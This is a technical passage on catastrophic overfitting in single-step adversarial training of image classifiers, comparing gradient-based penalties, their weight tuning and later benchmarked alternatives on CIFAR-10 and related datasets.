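So far, we have assumed that a network trained with FGSM stays robust only while its loss is nearly linear within the radius. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) question this in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*. They trained a small network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. They tested it on 1,000 images with ten-step PGD and tracked its local linearity with the gradient cosine that GradAlign uses.

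Without any penalty, robustness kept rising after the cosine had fallen considerably. It later declined, then recovered between epochs 20 and 60 even though the cosine was close to zero. With GradAlign, the cosine stayed high and robustness never declined. Sivashankar and Selvam conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

Some of the robustness that Sivashankar and Selvam's network regained may not have been real, because they measured it only with ten-step PGD. Like the one-step attack, PGD follows gradients, and it can fail when these change direction from point to point. This happened when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their patterns to a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained at 4/255. After the collapse, PGD could no longer find adversarial examples, but AutoAttack could. Sivashankar and Selvam also chose the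 small network because they lacked the computing power for a ResNet-18, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen linearity and robustness fall together.

If the recovery was real, it weakens the case against the gradient-norm penalty. The penalty could then protect a network without making its loss locally linear, and a run that had lost its robustness might regain it. Some of the weak runs at 16/255 might have ended during a temporary drop in robustness. Accuracies measured only at the end of 30 epochs can't show whether a drop was temporary or permanent.

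### Tiny gradient entries or large gradients?

Two other methods rest on seemingly contradictory ideas about gradient size. ZeroGrad (Golgooni et al., 2021) does not move pixels whose gradient entries are very small. ATAS (Huang et al., 2022) treats images with large gradients as the dangerous ones and gives them shorter steps.

Teymourian and colleagues justify ZeroGrad by comparing slope and curvature as before. Moving pixel i by ε raises the linear part of the loss by ε|gᵢ|. If that gain is tiny, even slight downward curvature can outweigh it, and the step lowers the loss. Their argument is loose because it matches each pixel with one eigenvalue of H, although an eigenvector usually involves many pixels. ZeroGrad also shortens the perturbation by leaving pixels out, which alone would improve the linear approximation.

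In ATAS, the step for each image depends on a running average v of its squared gradient length:

α = γ / (c + √v)

Teymourian and colleagues list settings of c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε. With these settings, an image with a gradient length of 0.01 gets a step of ε, while one with a gradient ten times as long gets a step of only 0.18ε.

The two ideas lead to opposite predictions about the gradient-norm penalty. If images with large gradients cause the collapse, the penalty should be well suited to preventing it, because squaring the gradient's length puts most of the weight on those images. Pan provides some indirect support for this view. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through a collapse, and 16% of those that were robust at first lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to have small margins between the correct class and its nearest rival.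 Other things being equal, the cross-entropy gradient is largest when the margin is small, so the penalty would concentrate on many of the images that fail first.

If tiny gradient entries cause the failure, scaling the gradient down with the penalty does not help, because the entries keep their relative sizes. It could even do harm, because it makes each pixel's slope smaller relative to the unchanged curvature.

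CURE fits both the ZeroGrad and ATAS explanations. It lowers the curvature that makes small gradient entries dangerous, and the factor 2‖g‖‖g′‖ in its decomposition gives more weight to images with large gradients. The instability of the gradient-norm penalty at 16/255 counts somewhat against the view that large gradients are the main cause, but doesn't refute it. The two explanations could both be partly right, since ZeroGrad concerns differences between pixels within an image and ATAS concerns differences between images.

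### Drift that the training loss hardly registers

Pan looks for the cause in the network's weights instead of its gradients. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan saved the current weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, which favors recent weights but changes more slowly than they do. The average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Pan then took six pairs from shortly before the collapse and six from shortly after. In each pair, Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way.

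The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any of the 12 paths. On the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its value, mostly in roughly the last third of the path. A network can therefore lose its robustness while the training loss hardly changes, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back to robust ones. Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift off a plateau, not a move to a better solution.

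An added penalty could counteract the move toward collapse if its value rises along the way. CURE's penalty probably does rise. In the 100 batches around the collapse, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. This cosine closely tracks gradient alignment, so the part of CURE's penalty that depends on gradient direction should grow unless the gradients become much shorter.

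The prediction is less favourable for the gradient-norm penalty. Pan sketches one way the weights can drift without raising the penalty. If the last layer widens the margins between the scores without changing any predicted class, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks, as in the earlier two-class example. The gradient-norm penalty then falls, so it would push the weights further in the same direction. CURE's penalty also falls, because both of its gradients shrink, and only GradAlign is unaffected. If this drift were the main cause of the collapse, CURE should have been unstable too. Its stable runs suggest that other changes matter more, or that its directional part was strong enough to compensate.

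Pan's account of why the weights drift assumes that the drift is random, with no persistent direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the moving average of the weights eventually drifts away too, and resetting the weights to that average doesn't rescue the run. Something must therefore push the weights steadily in one direction. A plausible candidate is the preference for easy features that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe.

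If there is a steady push, a penalty has to counteract it throughout training, and one that is barely strong enough would work in some runs and fail in others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this at 16/255 when they gave their own method, GradAlign, too little weight. Only some runs collapsed, and the average had a high standard deviation. The gradient-norm penalty's scattered results at the same radius look similar, although its weight was the best their grid search found.

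## How sensitive is each penalty to its weight, and how can the weight be chosen?

GradAlign tolerates a wide range of weights. At radius 16/255, any weight λ between 0.25 and 4 gave close to its best robust accuracy. For the gradient-norm penalty and CURE, Andriushchenko and Flammarion published only the weight that worked best at each of two radii. Those weights suggest that CURE needs far more retuning than the others when the radius changes. The best weight also depends on the pixel units and on how the code handles a batch, so a weight copied from one program to another can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

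### The weights found in 2020

Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose each weight by grid search, training networks with several candidate weights and keeping the best. The last column of the table also includes the penalty's own growth when the radius doubles and the network stays the same.

| Penalty | λ at 8/255 | λ at 16/255 | Increase in λ | Increase in effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
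| CURE | 700 | 20,000 | 29-fold | 114-fold |
| GradAlign | 0.2 | 2 | 10-fold | 40-fold |

For CURE, write the FGSM step as δ = εp, where p is the vector of gradient signs. Over a short step the gradient changes by about εHp, so

λ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ λε²‖Hp‖²

The effective weight on squared curvature is therefore λε². Doubling the radius multiplies it by four even if λ stays put, and the search raised λ by a further factor of 20,000/700, or 28.6. Together that makes 114. GradAlign's 1 − cos also grows with the square of a short step, which turns its tenfold increase into a 40-fold one. The gradient-norm penalty involves no step. Its weight merely kept pace with the l1 slope penalty built into FGSM training, whose weight is ε. (The approximation is crude for a ReLU network at these radii, so 114 and 40 are rough figures.)

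Some increase makes sense, because a longer step needs a straighter loss, but that doesn't explain why CURE's weight rose three times as much as GradAlign's. One possible reason is that the directional part of CURE, unlike GradAlign, is multiplied by the lengths of both gradients. If networks trained at 16/255 have shorter gradients, λ has to rise to penalize the same angle as strongly. Gradients 1.7 times shorter would account for the whole difference, since 1.7² is about 2.9. This is a guess, because the paper reports no gradient lengths. The difference could also be due to chance, since a coarse search can pick very different weights if many work about equally well.

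### Why a weight can't be copied

Pixel units matter because the gradient-norm penalty and CURE both square a derivative with respect to the pixels. If u = 255x is the same image on a scale from 0 to 255, then

∇_u ℓ = ∇_x ℓ / 255

and the squared norm is 255² = 65,025 times smaller. A gradient-norm weight of 1,000 on the 0 to 1 scale corresponds to about 65 million on the other. Many programs also divide the pixels by their standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 and the code differentiates with respect to the divided pixels, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 16. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left this normalisation out and kept pixel values between 0 and 1, so their pixel scale at least is clear.

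Batches have a similar effect. Training code usually averages the loss over a batch of B images before differentiating:

L = (1/B) Σ ℓ(xᵢ),  so  ∇_{xᵢ} L = (1/B) ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

If the code differentiates the mean loss over a batch of B images, each image's gradient is too small by a factor of B, and its squared norm by a factor of B². With 128 images, B² is 16,384, so a nominal weight of 1,000 acts like 0.06. If the code then sums the squared norms over the batch instead of averaging them, the penalty is too small by only a factor of B, and the same weight acts like 7.8.

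The 2020 paper gives its penalties for a single image and does not specify how the code treats a batch, but the size of the penalty weights suggests that it averages over the batch. Suppose an FGSM step at 8/255 raises the loss by 0.5. If the loss is nearly linear, ‖g‖₁ is about 16, and since ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂, the squared l2 norm is at least 0.083. With a weight of 1,000, the penalty adds at least 83 to the training loss. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every image has a loss of only 2.3, so training would favour that solution. The actual networks classified 77% of clean images correctly, so something must have shrunk their gradients, most likely averaging over the batch.

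The original CURE code may not include the factor of 1/B. *Recreating CURE curvature regularizer*, a question on a PyTorch forum, quotes the line that computes the penalty's gradient. The line passes PyTorch a vector with a one for every image, which suggests that the code keeps a separate loss for each image instead of averaging them. The poster worried that the line differentiates the difference of two losses, whereas the formula takes the difference of two gradients. A reply explains that the two are equal because differentiation is linear, and that the first can save some computation.

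These conventions make the published CURE weights hard to compare. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used λ = 4 for their ResNet-18, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 700 at 8/255. To put both on one scale, we can compare their weights on ‖Hz‖², where z is the FGSM direction scaled to unit length. The original weight becomes 4 · 1.5² = 9, assuming pixels between 0 and 1. The later weight becomes 700 · 3,072 · (8/255)², or about 2,100, if the code uses each image's own gradient, and 0.13 if it averages over 128 images. So the later penalty was either about 235 times stronger than the original or about 70 times weaker.

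Changing the batch size can also change the effective weight unintentionally. Double backpropagation takes a lot of memory, and for GradAlign on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut the batch from 128 to 100 images in the last stage of training. With a squared penalty and an averaged loss, that cut would have raised the effective weight by 64%. Half-precision training can cause a much larger error. The loss is usually multiplied by a large constant so that small derivatives don't round to zero. If the code doesn't divide the input gradient by this constant, the penalty includes the square of the constant.

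A programmer can avoid most of these problems by summing the batch's losses before differentiating. Each image then has its own gradient, not divided by the batch size, although batch normalisation causes slight cross-effects between images. The code can then average the squared norms.

Neither the pixel scale nor the batch average changes the GradAlign penalty, because a constant that multiplies both gradients cancels out of their cosine. This holds if the radius is in the same units as the pixels. Dividing the colour channels by different standard deviations changes the penalty slightly, because it scales some entries of the gradient more than others. The weight is also easy to interpret in terms of the loss. With λ = 0.2, a fall in alignment as large as in the epoch-23 collapse would raise the training loss by 0.18.

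### GradAlign's sweep

Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied GradAlign's weight at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with three seeds per weight and no early stopping. At small weights, some or all of the runs collapsed. The best weight was 2, where no run collapsed and the results were similar across seeds. Average robust accuracy was at least 26% for weights from 0.25 to 4. At higher weights it declined slowly, which they attributed to too much regularisation.

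Setting the weight too low is riskier than setting it slightly too high, because it can eliminate robust accuracy entirely rather than reduce it by a few points. Even GradAlign's weight can't be safely reused when the radius doubles, since the value tuned for 8/255, 0.2, is just below the good range for 16/255.

For the radii in between they interpolated on a logarithmic scale. With ε counted in brightness levels, their rule for CIFAR-10 is

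λ(ε) = 0.2 · 10^((ε − 8)/8)

This gives 0.06 at 4/255, 0.36 at 10/255 and 0.63 at 12/255. A straight line through the two tuned weights would already give a negative weight at 7/255. They report that no run with these weights collapsed, which they take as a sign that GradAlign doesn't need precise tuning. The evidence comes mainly from the radii above 6/255, since plain FGSM training doesn't collapse below that.

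The rule holds only for FGSM training on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the weight was 2.5 at 8/255, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 weight at that radius, and rose only 1.6-fold to 4 at 16/255. When GradAlign was combined with two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, the weight was 0.1 at both radii, a twentieth of the FGSM weight at 16/255. The ImageNet experiments covered only weights of 0.01 and 0.1, at radii where training did not collapse even without the penalty.

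They also chose GradAlign's weights at 8/255 and 16/255 using results on the test images, which gives it a small advantage over methods with no weight to tune, such as PGD training. The advantage is probably no more than about a point, given how flat the sweep is near its best value.

### What can be inferred about the other two

Without a sweep, the tuned weights show how the best value changes with the radius but not how sharply accuracy falls on either side of it. CURE's best weight changes the most, growing on a logarithmic scale by about 52% per brightness level, compared with 33% for GradAlign and 9% for the gradient-norm penalty. A CURE weight tuned at 8/255 would be less than half the interpolated value at 10/255 and 29 times too small at 16/255. Whether that would cause a collapse depends on how wide CURE's working range is. GradAlign works with weights down to an eighth of its best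 value, and if CURE's range is similar, a weight 29 times too small is far outside it.

The gradient-norm penalty's best weight hardly changed, but some runs at 16/255 lost their robustness even at that weight. A larger weight might have stabilised them, but clean accuracy was already the lowest of any method in the comparison. The paper does not specify how the search ranked the candidate weights. If it ranked them by average robust accuracy, any weight that trained stably must have averaged less than about 13.6%, not much better than guessing. In that case, no weight in the search was large enough to keep every run stable without making them all nearly useless. Ranking by the worst run might have led to a different weight, with stable training but very low robust accuracy.

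### Choosing a weight

The weight should be tuned on images held out from the training set, perhaps 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000, and the test set should be used only after the weight is chosen. The weight has to be tuned separately for each perturbation radius.

Candidate weights should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For GradAlign, a factor of four between neighbours is fine enough, because a range as wide as 0.25 to 4 will always contain at least two candidates. For the other two penalties, the units may be uncertain by several powers of ten, so it helps to measure the penalty first. One can train with plain FGSM for an epoch, record the average unweighted penalty and the average loss, and centre the search on the λ that makes the weighted penalty about 1% of the loss. The exact fraction matters little if the first pass covers two powers of ten on either side in factors of ten.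 A second pass can then use factors of two or three around the best candidates.

Robustness should be checked during training as well as at the end. Running ten-step PGD on 500 held-out images after every epoch adds about 6% to the gradient computations of plain FGSM training. FGSM accuracy on the same images should also be logged, because the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is the clearest warning. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients at the two ends of the attack step, which takes even less computation. FGSM + CURE already computes both gradients for its penalty.

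If the weight is too small, catastrophic overfitting can still occur, with PGD accuracy falling while FGSM accuracy jumps. Clean accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this failure, since it hardly rose in the failed gradient-norm runs at 16/255. Results that vary widely between seeds are another sign that the weight is too small, even if their average is acceptable.

When the weight is too large, results are similar across seeds and PGD lowers accuracy only slightly more than FGSM, but clean and robust accuracy are both lower than at the next smaller weight. In the extreme case, the network gives every image the same label, so its accuracy is the same with and without an attack and equals the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on SVHN. A large radius can cause this even without a penalty. To prevent it on SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion gradually raised the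 radius from zero over the first five epochs for every method.

A single collapse is enough to reject a weight, so running the seeds one after another and stopping at the first failure saves computation. Accepting a weight takes several successful runs, because one that fails in one run out of five still passes three seeds about half the time and ten seeds about 11% of the time. Three seeds are enough for the first comparison, but ten are better for the final candidate. Among the weights with no failed run, the one with the highest average is a reasonable choice. If two are about equal, the larger is preferable, since GradAlign's sweep suggests that a weight that is too large does less harm than one that is too small.

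The chosen network should then be tested with PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack, because a search that relies only on gradient attacks could select for gradient masking, especially with the gradient-norm penalty or CURE.

### Learning rate, training length and early stopping

A weight is tuned for a particular training schedule and may not suit another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tuned their CIFAR-10 weights with 30 epochs and a learning rate that peaks at 0.3. At 24/255 and 32/255, they lowered the peak to 0.1 and kept GradAlign's weight at 2, although their interpolation rule would have given 20 and 200, and no run collapsed. Because they did not vary the learning rate and the weight separately, it is unclear whether the smaller learning rate made up for the smaller weight or the rule gives weights that are larger than necessary beyond 16/255.

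Shortening the runs to speed up the search is risky. The plain FGSM collapses described earlier came at epochs 13 and 23, so a ten-epoch trial would have missed both. A run whose weight is barely large enough can also collapse later if training is extended. GradAlign's longer runs at 8/255 did not collapse, but their robust accuracy was slightly lower and their clean accuracy slightly higher than after 30 epochs.

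The weight can also change during training. On SVHN, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a CURE weight of 4 for ten epochs, 8 for the next five and 12 for the last five. On CIFAR-10 they kept the weight fixed but gradually lengthened the step, which had a similar effect because, at fixed curvature, halving the step quarters the penalty. The gradual start presumably gave their pretrained networks time to adapt. It may work less well for FGSM + CURE at a large radius, where the penalty has to be strong enough before the collapse begins.

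Early stopping should be off while comparing weights, because it hides the failures that the search is meant to find. Saving the best checkpoint is fine, and if that checkpoint is far more robust than the final network, the weight was probably too small. In the final run, saving a checkpoint is an easy way to protect against a rare collapse.

### The cost of the search

Testing seven weights with three seeds each takes 21 runs per radius. GradAlign makes training take three times as long, so the search takes as much time as 63 plain FGSM runs, and CURE should be similar. Based on the number of backward passes, ten-step PGD training takes about 5.5 times as long as plain FGSM. About 11 complete PGD runs would therefore fit in the same time, and PGD has no penalty weight to tune. A coarse first pass with one seed and early rejection of failed runs might halve the search time, but the search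 would still take longer than a few PGD runs.

Teymourian and colleagues object to fast methods that need separate tuning for each dataset and network, because the tuning uses up the time that one-step training was supposed to save. The objection is strongest for CURE, whose weight has to change so much with the radius. It is weaker when one search serves many later runs on the same data at the same radius, or when results depend so little on the exact weight, as with GradAlign, that two or three trials are enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest computing the penalty on only part of each batch, which would make every run in the search faster. For a squared penalty, the code would then have to divide by the right number of images, or the effective weight would change.

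## How do the penalties compare with later ways of preventing the collapse?

Later penalties similar to the gradient-norm penalty and CURE also prevent catastrophic overfitting at 8/255, but there is little evidence of how well they work at 16/255. Methods without a gradient penalty have matched GradAlign's robustness in about a third of its training time. None of the later studies discussed below repeated FGSM + CURE.

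### The gradient norm without the square

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, came closest to repeating the 2020 test of the gradient-norm penalty. Their version, GradNorm, minimises

ℓ(x + δ) + β‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂

where δ is the FGSM step and β is the penalty weight. The only change is that the norm is not squared, so images with long gradients dominate the penalty less. The derivative of ‖g‖₂ with respect to g always has length 1, so GradNorm pushes equally hard on short and long gradients, while the squared penalty mostly leaves short ones alone.

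They chose this penalty after tracking the gradient norm during plain FGSM training. The norm jumped roughly sixfold at epoch 11, the same epoch in which the network collapsed. This timing doesn't show that large gradients caused the collapse, and in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run the norm rose only after the collapse. But a penalty applies from the first batch, so it can work even if the norm doesn't rise before the collapse.

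The main test used CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant that normalises its signals before each convolution. Training lasted 110 epochs, and the learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 100. The 2020 trial lasted only 30 epochs and lowered the learning rate earlier.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% | not reported |
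| FGSM + GradNorm | 82.3% | 45.9% | 42.7% | 109 |
| FGSM + WeightNorm | 81.7% | 46.9% | 42.8% | 42 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.6% | 44.0% | 56 |
| Ten-step PGD | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% | not reported |

GradNorm prevented the collapse but was slightly less robust than GradAlign, much like the squared penalty. In the new AutoAttack results, GradNorm's accuracy was 3.2 points lower than under PGD, compared with 3.6 points lower for GradAlign and 3.7 for ten-step PGD training, so there is no sign that GradNorm merely masked its gradients at this radius.

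At 16/255, where the squared penalty had averaged 13.64 ± 11.2%, GradNorm reached 25.1% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 58.6% on clean images. It was nearly as robust as CURE was in 2020 and about four points less accurate on clean images, though the training schedules differed. Li and colleagues gave no spread for this result. The small deviations they reported at 8/255 come from evaluating the final network three times, so they measure randomness in the attack, not differences between training runs.

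The result is therefore compatible with the unstable runs of 2020, at least one of which must also have ended above 20%. If the penalty fails in two runs out of five, as in the simplest reconstruction of those results, a single run has a 60% chance of succeeding. They also did not report AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255, where GradAlign had lost more than eight points.

GradNorm did relatively well on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, where FGSM with a random start ended at 0%. GradNorm reached 46.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.8% for GradAlign, and its clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, GradNorm reached 22.3% under PGD-50-10, the lowest of the six remedies that Li and colleagues proposed.

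GradNorm took 2.7 times as long as plain FGSM training, which needed 40 seconds per epoch, while GradAlign took only 1.4 times as long, or 56 seconds. Li and colleagues attribute GradNorm's slowness to second-order backpropagation, but GradAlign needs that too. The GradAlign timing is probably the unusual one, since two other studies discussed below found that it took 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM, close to the original threefold estimate. The 56-second figure is therefore weak evidence that penalising one gradient must take longer than comparing two.

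### Penalising the first layer instead

Li and colleagues also looked for a penalty that would avoid double backpropagation. WeightNorm penalises the difference between the first convolutional layer's outputs on the clean image and on the FGSM image. A convolution is linear, so with W for that layer's weights the difference is simply

W(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ

WeightNorm measures the size of Wδ with the l1 norm and treats δ as a constant, so an ordinary backward pass is enough to train the network's weights. It added two seconds to an epoch, while GradNorm added 69, and their AutoAttack accuracy was practically the same. Any penalty weight between 6 and 12 prevented the collapse.

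WeightNorm targets filters that respond strongly to fine-grained perturbations, like the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their four-filter network. Its success in an 18-layer network suggests that the first layer matters there too, although they found no single filter responsible at that depth. WeightNorm does not directly control how later layers process the signal, and its AutoAttack accuracy on the WideResNet was 1.3 points below GradNorm's.

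At 16/255, WeightNorm matched GradNorm's 25.1% and had slightly higher clean accuracy, again without a reported spread. If repeated runs confirm this, there is little practical reason left to use GradNorm on a small network.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Two other methods are closer to CURE because they penalise nonlinearity rather than steepness. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) add the error of the linear approximation to the loss on adversarial images:

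λ|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩|

On a quadratic loss, this term equals ½λ|δᵀHδ|, which measures the curvature along the step. CURE also penalises changes in the gradient at right angles to the step, which this term does not measure. Qin and colleagues had used the same error, but needed several gradient steps to find where it was largest.

Li and Yu's method, SEAT, searches with one step from a random start. Its attack tries to raise two quantities together: the highest wrong score minus the correct score, and the linearity error. Apart from its sign, the derivative of the linearity error with respect to δ is

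∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)

CURE penalises the squared length of this same vector. SEAT uses it to move the training image towards places where the linear approximation fails, then trains the network to be more linear there.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SEAT reached 49.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and GradAlign reached 46.8%. Under AutoAttack they were nearly equal, at 44.3% for SEAT and 44.1% for GradAlign. Adding "flooding", which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen floor, raised SEAT to 45.8%. TRADES, a multi-step method, reached 46.4%.

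Li and Yu claim that SEAT matches ten-step training with 3% of the computation, but this figure compares 30 epochs of SEAT with 100 epochs of TRADES. Per epoch, SEAT took 1.5 minutes and TRADES took 13.2, a ratio of about 11%. SEAT was also only 15% slower than plain FGSM, even though its loss includes a term containing ∇ℓ(x), and training on that term exactly requires double backpropagation. The code may avoid this by treating the gradient as a constant, but Li and Yu do not discuss it.

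The ablation provides more evidence about the linearity penalty's effect on robustness than about its effect on catastrophic overfitting. Without the penalty, SEAT still had 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the other parts of the method were already preventing the collapse at 8/255. In a separate sweep, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 46.29% to 52.47% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.41% to 81.12%. Li and Yu also trained with larger radii over five seeds and concluded that SEAT avoided the collapse. They plotted those accuracies but did not tabulate them, so there are no exact values to compare with the 2020 results at 16/255.

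Rocamora and colleagues proposed the other method, ELLE, in 2024. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, ELLE draws two random points xₐ and x_b from the box around the image and a random number α between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at a point between them with the value on a straight line:

x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b

( ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(xₐ) − αℓ(x_b) )²

This takes three forward passes and no input gradients, so the penalty does not require double backpropagation. For a quadratic loss, with d = x_b − xₐ, it equals

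¼α²(1 − α)²(dᵀHd)²

Averaged over random pairs, (dᵀHd)² is at least about 0.6ε⁴‖H‖_F². ELLE therefore limits the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which was the starting point of CURE's derivation, without relying on one chosen direction. If the Hessian stays the same, doubling the radius multiplies the penalty by 16, so the appropriate weight may change considerably with the radius. Teymourian and colleagues write that ELLE also works with large perturbations and long training, but its results over several seeds in the benchmark below, probably at 8/255, are less reassuring.

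### Preventing the collapse without a gradient penalty

Adding noise is the simplest alternative. N-FGSM adds unclipped noise of up to 2ε per pixel, then takes an FGSM step of length ε. The training images are therefore at many different distances from the originals, which makes the network less likely to overfit to one step length.

The noise need not change during training. Li and colleagues gave each image one fixed noise pattern for the whole run and reached 45.2% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 45.4% with fresh noise. They also computed the FGSM step on masked images, in which some pixels were set to zero. Masking 30% of the pixels at random prevented the collapse, but masking 20% or less only postponed it. A fixed mask also prevented the collapse if it covered at least 40% of the pixels.

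SORA, the adaptive method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates curvature by comparing the slope along the attack direction at the two ends of the step. Call the ratio of the second slope to the first v. The longest step allowed for any pixel is

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) )

and each pixel gets a random step between 0 and α*. At 8/255, SORA allows the maximum of 2ε as long as v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0.2, the limit drops to 6.4/255 and the average step to 3.2/255. SORA averages v over earlier batches, using gradients that training has already computed, so the adjustment takes almost no extra time.

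Weight averaging keeps a robust copy of the network instead of changing the attack. With a decay of 0.9995, each batch replaces 0.05% of the running average with the current weights. After a collapse that lasts 75 batches, like the steep phase Pan observed, only about 4% of the average comes from weights saved since the collapse began. After another five epochs of training, that share exceeds 60%. Averaging therefore gives temporary protection, which agrees with Pan's finding that the average eventually fails too under plain FGSM training.

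A change of architecture can also help. Li and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, whose smoothness depends on a parameter a:

(1/a) · log(1 + exp(ax))

The second derivative of softplus never exceeds a/4, and softplus approaches ReLU as a grows without bound. Training became more stable as a decreased, as expected if sharp changes in the gradient cause the collapse. With a = 2 and a larger stride in the first layer (so that the filter skips every other position), a network reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.1% on clean images, with no gradient penalty. Both figures were higher than GradAlign's in the same study. At 16/255, softplus alone kept 25.2% robust accuracy but only 35.2% clean accuracy, while the larger stride alone ended at 0% robust accuracy.

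### Accuracy and training time under one protocol

Most of these results are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and data differ. To remove these differences, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method, using three seeds and no additional data. They also used weight averaging and label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, they used a PreActResNet-18.

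The table shows some of their averages. LIET removes label information when generating the attack, and FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations found earlier in training. FGSM-RS-CS is a variant of random-start FGSM designed to converge more smoothly.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% | 476 |
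| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 | 19.55% | 187 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 | 18.74% | 167 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% | 136 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 | 16.33% | 135 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 | 14.87% | 135 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 49 | 18.81% | 321 |

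The paper does not state the perturbation radius, but accuracies of this size on CIFAR-10 point to the usual 8/255.

GradAlign ranked eleventh of 21 methods by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was the slowest single-step method. N-FGSM was practically as robust and trained in about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign was less robust than PGD training with weight averaging and also took longer, even though single-step training is meant to be faster.

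On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI and LIET came within a point of PGD training with weight averaging and took less than 40% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads PGD training with weight averaging by only 0.11 points, which is too small to mean much. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so independent runs would be useful, though they published the code and configuration files.

Weight averaging accounts for a large part of the progress. PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without it and 50.49% with it, and averaging added only about 1% to training time. No method in the table beats GradAlign by that much. An older penalty tested without averaging may therefore look much worse beside current methods than it would under equal conditions.

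### Failed runs in the benchmark

The benchmark is less useful for counting collapses because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. A run could lose all its robustness later without affecting its score. For example, plain FGSM had an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28 ± 0.30% on CIFAR-10, although it ended near 0% in every run of the 2020 comparison at 8/255. Its low clean accuracy suggests that the saved networks come from early in training.

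ELLE still had trouble on CIFAR-10 even with this selection. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 32.46 ± 25.27%, which Pan and Yao attribute to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to initialisation. They did not list the individual runs, but two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give this mean and deviation.

| Attack | Two healthy ELLE runs | Failed ELLE run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 53% | 47% |
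| PGD-50 | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

If this reconstruction is right, the failed network had nearly normal accuracy under the attack that Pan and Yao used to choose checkpoints. PGD's extra steps exposed part of the weakness and AutoAttack exposed nearly all of it, which is the pattern gradient masking would produce. Reporting only the average accuracy under PGD-10, or only a single lucky run, would have hidden the failure. On Tiny-ImageNet, all three ELLE runs did well, with a deviation of only 0.21 points.

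ELLE's failure shows that lowering average nonlinearity with a penalty does not guarantee robustness. CURE may fail too, since its five steady runs at 16/255 were evaluated only with PGD.

### Tuning and harder datasets

A method that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets unless it is retuned. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the highest of any single-step method. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 14.41%, below plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual penalty weight of 4 made training collapse on datasets with more classes, so they lowered it to 1. An unsuitable weight may explain the CIFAR-100 result, but Pan and Yao do not say which weight they used.

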